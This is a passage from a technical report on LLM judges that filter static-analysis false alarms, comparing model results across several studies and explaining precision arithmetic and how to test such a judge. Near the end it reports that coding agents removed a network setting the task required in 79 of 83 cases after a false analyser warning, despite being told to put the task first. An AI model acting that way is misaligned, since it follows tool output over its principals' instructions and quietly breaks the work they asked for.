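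Iranmanesh and colleagues treat false alarms as the positive class, so their "recall" is the share of false alarms that a model dismissed. The next table uses this report's terms to restate their results on OpenVuln, a set of 58 warnings from seven open-source Java projects.

| Model | False alarms dismissed | Real flaws dismissed | Precision of the remaining warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (CodeQL alone) | 0 of 35 | 0 of 23 | 40% |
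| GPT-5 | 32 of 35 | 0 of 23 | 88% |
| Grok 4 | 30 of 35 | 0 of 23 | 82% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33 of 35 | 5 of 23 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 of 35 | 0 of 23 | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 35 | 0 of 23 | 46% |

Gemini's result is surprising because it was one of the two best models on the other dataset, which has 1,974 warnings about the small artificial programs in the OWASP Benchmark. It dismissed over 85% of the false alarms there, and about 98% of its dismissals were correct. The older Mixtral 8x7B, by contrast, did worse on the OWASP programs than on OpenVuln, with F1 scores of 22% and 77% when false alarms are the positive class.

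OpenVuln is too small to rank models reliably. Two projects supplied 29 of its 35 false alarms, so a model that misjudges one recurring pattern can fail most of the test. Its labels come from comparing each warning with the repair of a known vulnerability, so some "false" alarms may be real flaws that nobody had reported. The ZeroFalse template lowered Gemini's F1 for false alarms on OpenVuln to 37%, from 62% with a plain prompt, although it helped the other nine models. A team can't assume that a tool's published results will hold for a different model or for the team's own code.

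*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 433 warnings from everyday work at Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. Tencent's own analyser had raised them in advertising software, about null pointers, array limits and division by zero. Two rounds of human review had confirmed 105 as real bugs. The table compares a plain prompt with LLM4PFA, which extracts the conditions along the reported path and has the model work out whether a run of the program could satisfy them all.

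| Model | Plain prompt: recall | Plain prompt: false alarms dismissed | LLM4PFA: recall | LLM4PFA: false alarms dismissed | LLM4PFA: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 83% | 26% | 88% | 94% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84% | 29% | 86% | 95% | 84% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 62% | 52% | 79% | 98% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 45% | 75% | 98% | 93% |

With the plain prompt, balanced accuracy was about 55% to 57%, close to guessing. LLM4PFA raised it to at least 86% for every model, so most of the gain came from how the tool broke up the task, not from the choice of model. A developer needs about ten minutes to check a warning, so checking all 433 would take 72 hours. With Claude Opus 4, LLM4PFA would reduce this to about 112 warnings and 19 hours, but it would also discard 13 real bugs. Du and colleagues say companies expect a recall of at least 90%, which no model reached, and they suggest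 using the method to replace one of the two review rounds.

### How a first filter raises precision

As shown earlier, a judge with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate has a precision of only 16% when 2% of the code breaks the rule. Now suppose an analyser first examines 10,000 fragments, 200 of which break the rule, and that it catches 90% of these violations and flags 5% of the compliant fragments. It passes on 180 violations and 490 compliant fragments, so the base rate among the code that reaches the judge is 27% instead of 2%. The judge keeps 162 of the violations and 49 of the others, and precision rises to 77%. Each filter multiplies the ratio of violations to compliant code by its recall divided by its false-alarm rate:

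1 : 49 → (× 0.90 ÷ 0.05) → 18 : 49 → (× 0.90 ÷ 0.10) → 162 : 49

However, recall falls to 81%, because the analyser has to report a violation and the judge has to confirm it. The judge can't recover violations that the analyser missed.

By the same arithmetic, Tencent's precision figures are probably higher than one would get in everyday use. Real bugs made up 24% of the 433 warnings, but under 10% with the records that Du and colleagues left out, mostly for lack of surrounding code. If 10% of warnings were real bugs, the precision of LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 would be about 62%.

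The calculation also assumes that the two filters make unrelated errors. A model may also wrongly flag the compliant code that an analyser wrongly flags. If the judge wrongly keeps 30% of such code instead of 10%, precision in the example is 52%.

The model's errors can also depend on the analyser's notes. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models C and C++ functions along with notes from an analyser, some of them false. A false assurance that the code contained a needed safety check lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 points. A false claim that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, apparently because the models looked for the check and found it. When a separate call first compared each note with the code, accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points for one model and by a smaller, non-significant amount for another. An analyser's warnings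 are therefore safer to pass on than its assurances, unless the assurances are verified first.

A team that must not miss real bugs can leave the final decision to the analyser. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, tested this on 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, 40 of them real bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision, it dismissed between 11 and 18 of the 40, depending on the tool around it. A model can dismiss a real bug because the code looks safe. In one case, the code checks that a number is at most 16, which makes the loop that follows look safe, but a large negative number passes the check and can turn into 17 when the program stores it in a smaller variable.

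In the researchers' own tool, EVIDENT, the model only builds a small test program around the suspicious code, and a precise analyser then tries to prove that the error can't occur. With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT dismissed 102 of the 160 false alarms and none of the 40 real bugs. It left more false alarms on the list than the tools that let the model decide. With only 40 real bugs, the true rate of wrongly dismissed bugs could still be as high as about 9%. The researchers had also developed EVIDENT's safeguards on the same 200 warnings, though with a different model.

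### The model speaks only when confident

Google's AutoCommenter works without an analyser. Its model received a source file and returned each violation's position, a link to the practice the code broke, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In one example, a Go function called `Add` has the comment "Return a sum", and the model links to the advice that such comments should begin with the function's name. The model learned to do this from past reviews in which a human reviewer linked to one of the company's guides. These reviews were a tiny part of its more than three billion training examples, and the rest covered other programming tasks.

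The first threshold, 0.98 for every practice, hid many correct comments. Vijayvergiya and colleagues then tried one threshold per programming language, but the model gave some practices higher scores than others whether or not it was right, so a few practices dominated the comments. They finally calculated a separate threshold for each practice from past reviews kept out of the training data. They also removed comments on lines the author hadn't changed, which were 80% of the total, because developers rarely act on those.

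About 3,000 volunteers used the system first, and they rated only 54% of the comments they gave feedback on as useful. Fifteen other developers rated about 370 of these comments and found 60% useful. Some comments were wrong. Others were correct but not worth acting on, such as a complaint about a missing full stop. Others linked to a page with so much advice that the code's author couldn't tell which part applied. Blocking comments about 17 practices would have raised the volunteers' rating to 66%. Vijayvergiya and colleagues then blocked five more practices and rewrote the summaries of the most common ones. After that, more than 80% of comments were rated useful, and in 2023 Google gave the system to all its developers.

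Developers gave feedback on only about one comment in ten, so the 80% is not a precision. The changes they made to their code are better evidence. In half of 6,000 cases, the comment no longer applied when the author merged the change. A manual check of 40 of these cases suggested that the author had acted on the comment in 80% of them, which implies that about 40% of all comments led to a fix. A comparison of developers with and without AutoCommenter found no significant change in the time spent on reviews and a slight gain in coding speed.

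The thresholds also left many practices almost unchecked. Just 85 practices accounted for 90% of AutoCommenter's comments, but only 35% of the human reviewers' comments that included a link.

AutoCommenter's model could read only about 200 lines at once, and it had to learn each practice from examples. Newer models that take the rule in the prompt have neither limit. Newer tools, such as Semgrep's 2026 product, also narrow the model's task by asking about one place in the code at a time. AutoCommenter's separate confidence threshold for each rule is still worth copying, but a general model doesn't always return a usable confidence score. The share of repeated calls that flag the code can replace that score, although it will also be high when the model wrongly flags the code every time.

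### How to test a judge on one new rule

Take the rule "Make sure that every file the function opens is closed, even if an error occurs." Before testing any model, the team collects functions that clearly break the rule, functions that clearly obey it, and borderline cases such as this one:

```
def open_log(path):
    return open(path, "a")
```

The function `open_log` leaves a file open, but its purpose is to return an open file to its caller. Two people label all the examples separately, without seeing a model's answer. If they disagree about `open_log`, the rule is incomplete, and adding a sentence such as "A function may return an open file to its caller" settles the case for both people and models. Cases that remain undecided belong in a separate group, because a model's errors on them are weak evidence of how well it judges.

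The team then divides the examples in two. It uses one half to write the prompt template and choose the threshold, and sets the other half aside until both are final. Liu and Gao's results show why this split matters. Their best instruction for making models less likely to accept an analyser's assurances raised accuracy by 18 points on the data they had used to compare instructions, but the gain didn't hold up on new data.

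The test itself yields two error rates, each of which needs an interval. For small error rates, the Wilson interval is more reliable than adding and subtracting two standard errors. If *p* is the measured share, *n* the number of examples and *z* = 1.96, it runs between

( *p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*² ) ) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

Suppose the judge catches 92 of 100 violations and wrongly flags 6 of 200 compliant functions. Its recall then lies between 85% and 96%, and its false-alarm rate between 1.4% and 6.4%. Where violations are rare, precision is still very uncertain because it varies widely across that range of false-alarm rates. The team may therefore need more compliant examples, which are usually easier to find than violations.

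The right threshold depends on what each error costs. If a function breaks the rule with probability *p*, flagging it costs (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm on average, and passing it costs *p* × the cost of a missed violation. Flagging is therefore the better choice when

*p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed violation)

If a missed violation is four times as bad as a false alarm, the judge should flag anything with a probability above 20%. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 90%. Google arrived at a similar figure for its analysis platform, Tricorder. According to *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), developers ignored or switched off analysers when more than about 10% of their warnings were false. These thresholds apply to real probabilities, and a model's confidence score may not be one. The team can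 check this on the first half of the examples by counting how many functions with a score near 0.9 break the rule, after adjusting for the lower rate of violations in everyday code.

False alarms do more harm when a coding agent receives them, because an agent tends to act on a bad warning that a developer could ignore. In a test described in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), an analyser flagged a network setting that the task required. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although they had been instructed to put the task first. The damage could go unnoticed until somebody deployed the program.

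The test results hold only for the model, prompt template and wording of the rule that were tested. Providers can change a model without changing its name, so the test is worth rerunning on a schedule as well as after every known update. When the rule changes, the team has to relabel the examples before rerunning the test. When the coding agent changes version, the team needs newly labelled examples of its work, because the judge's error rates may differ on them.

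Developers will complain about false alarms, but not about violations that the judge missed. Finding these by hand is slow. If 2% of functions break the rule and the judge catches 90% of them, a reviewer would have to read about 450 unflagged functions to find one miss. Planting a few known violations in the code that the judge checks takes less work. This will show if recall suddenly drops, but it won't measure recall on real violations, which are often harder to spot.
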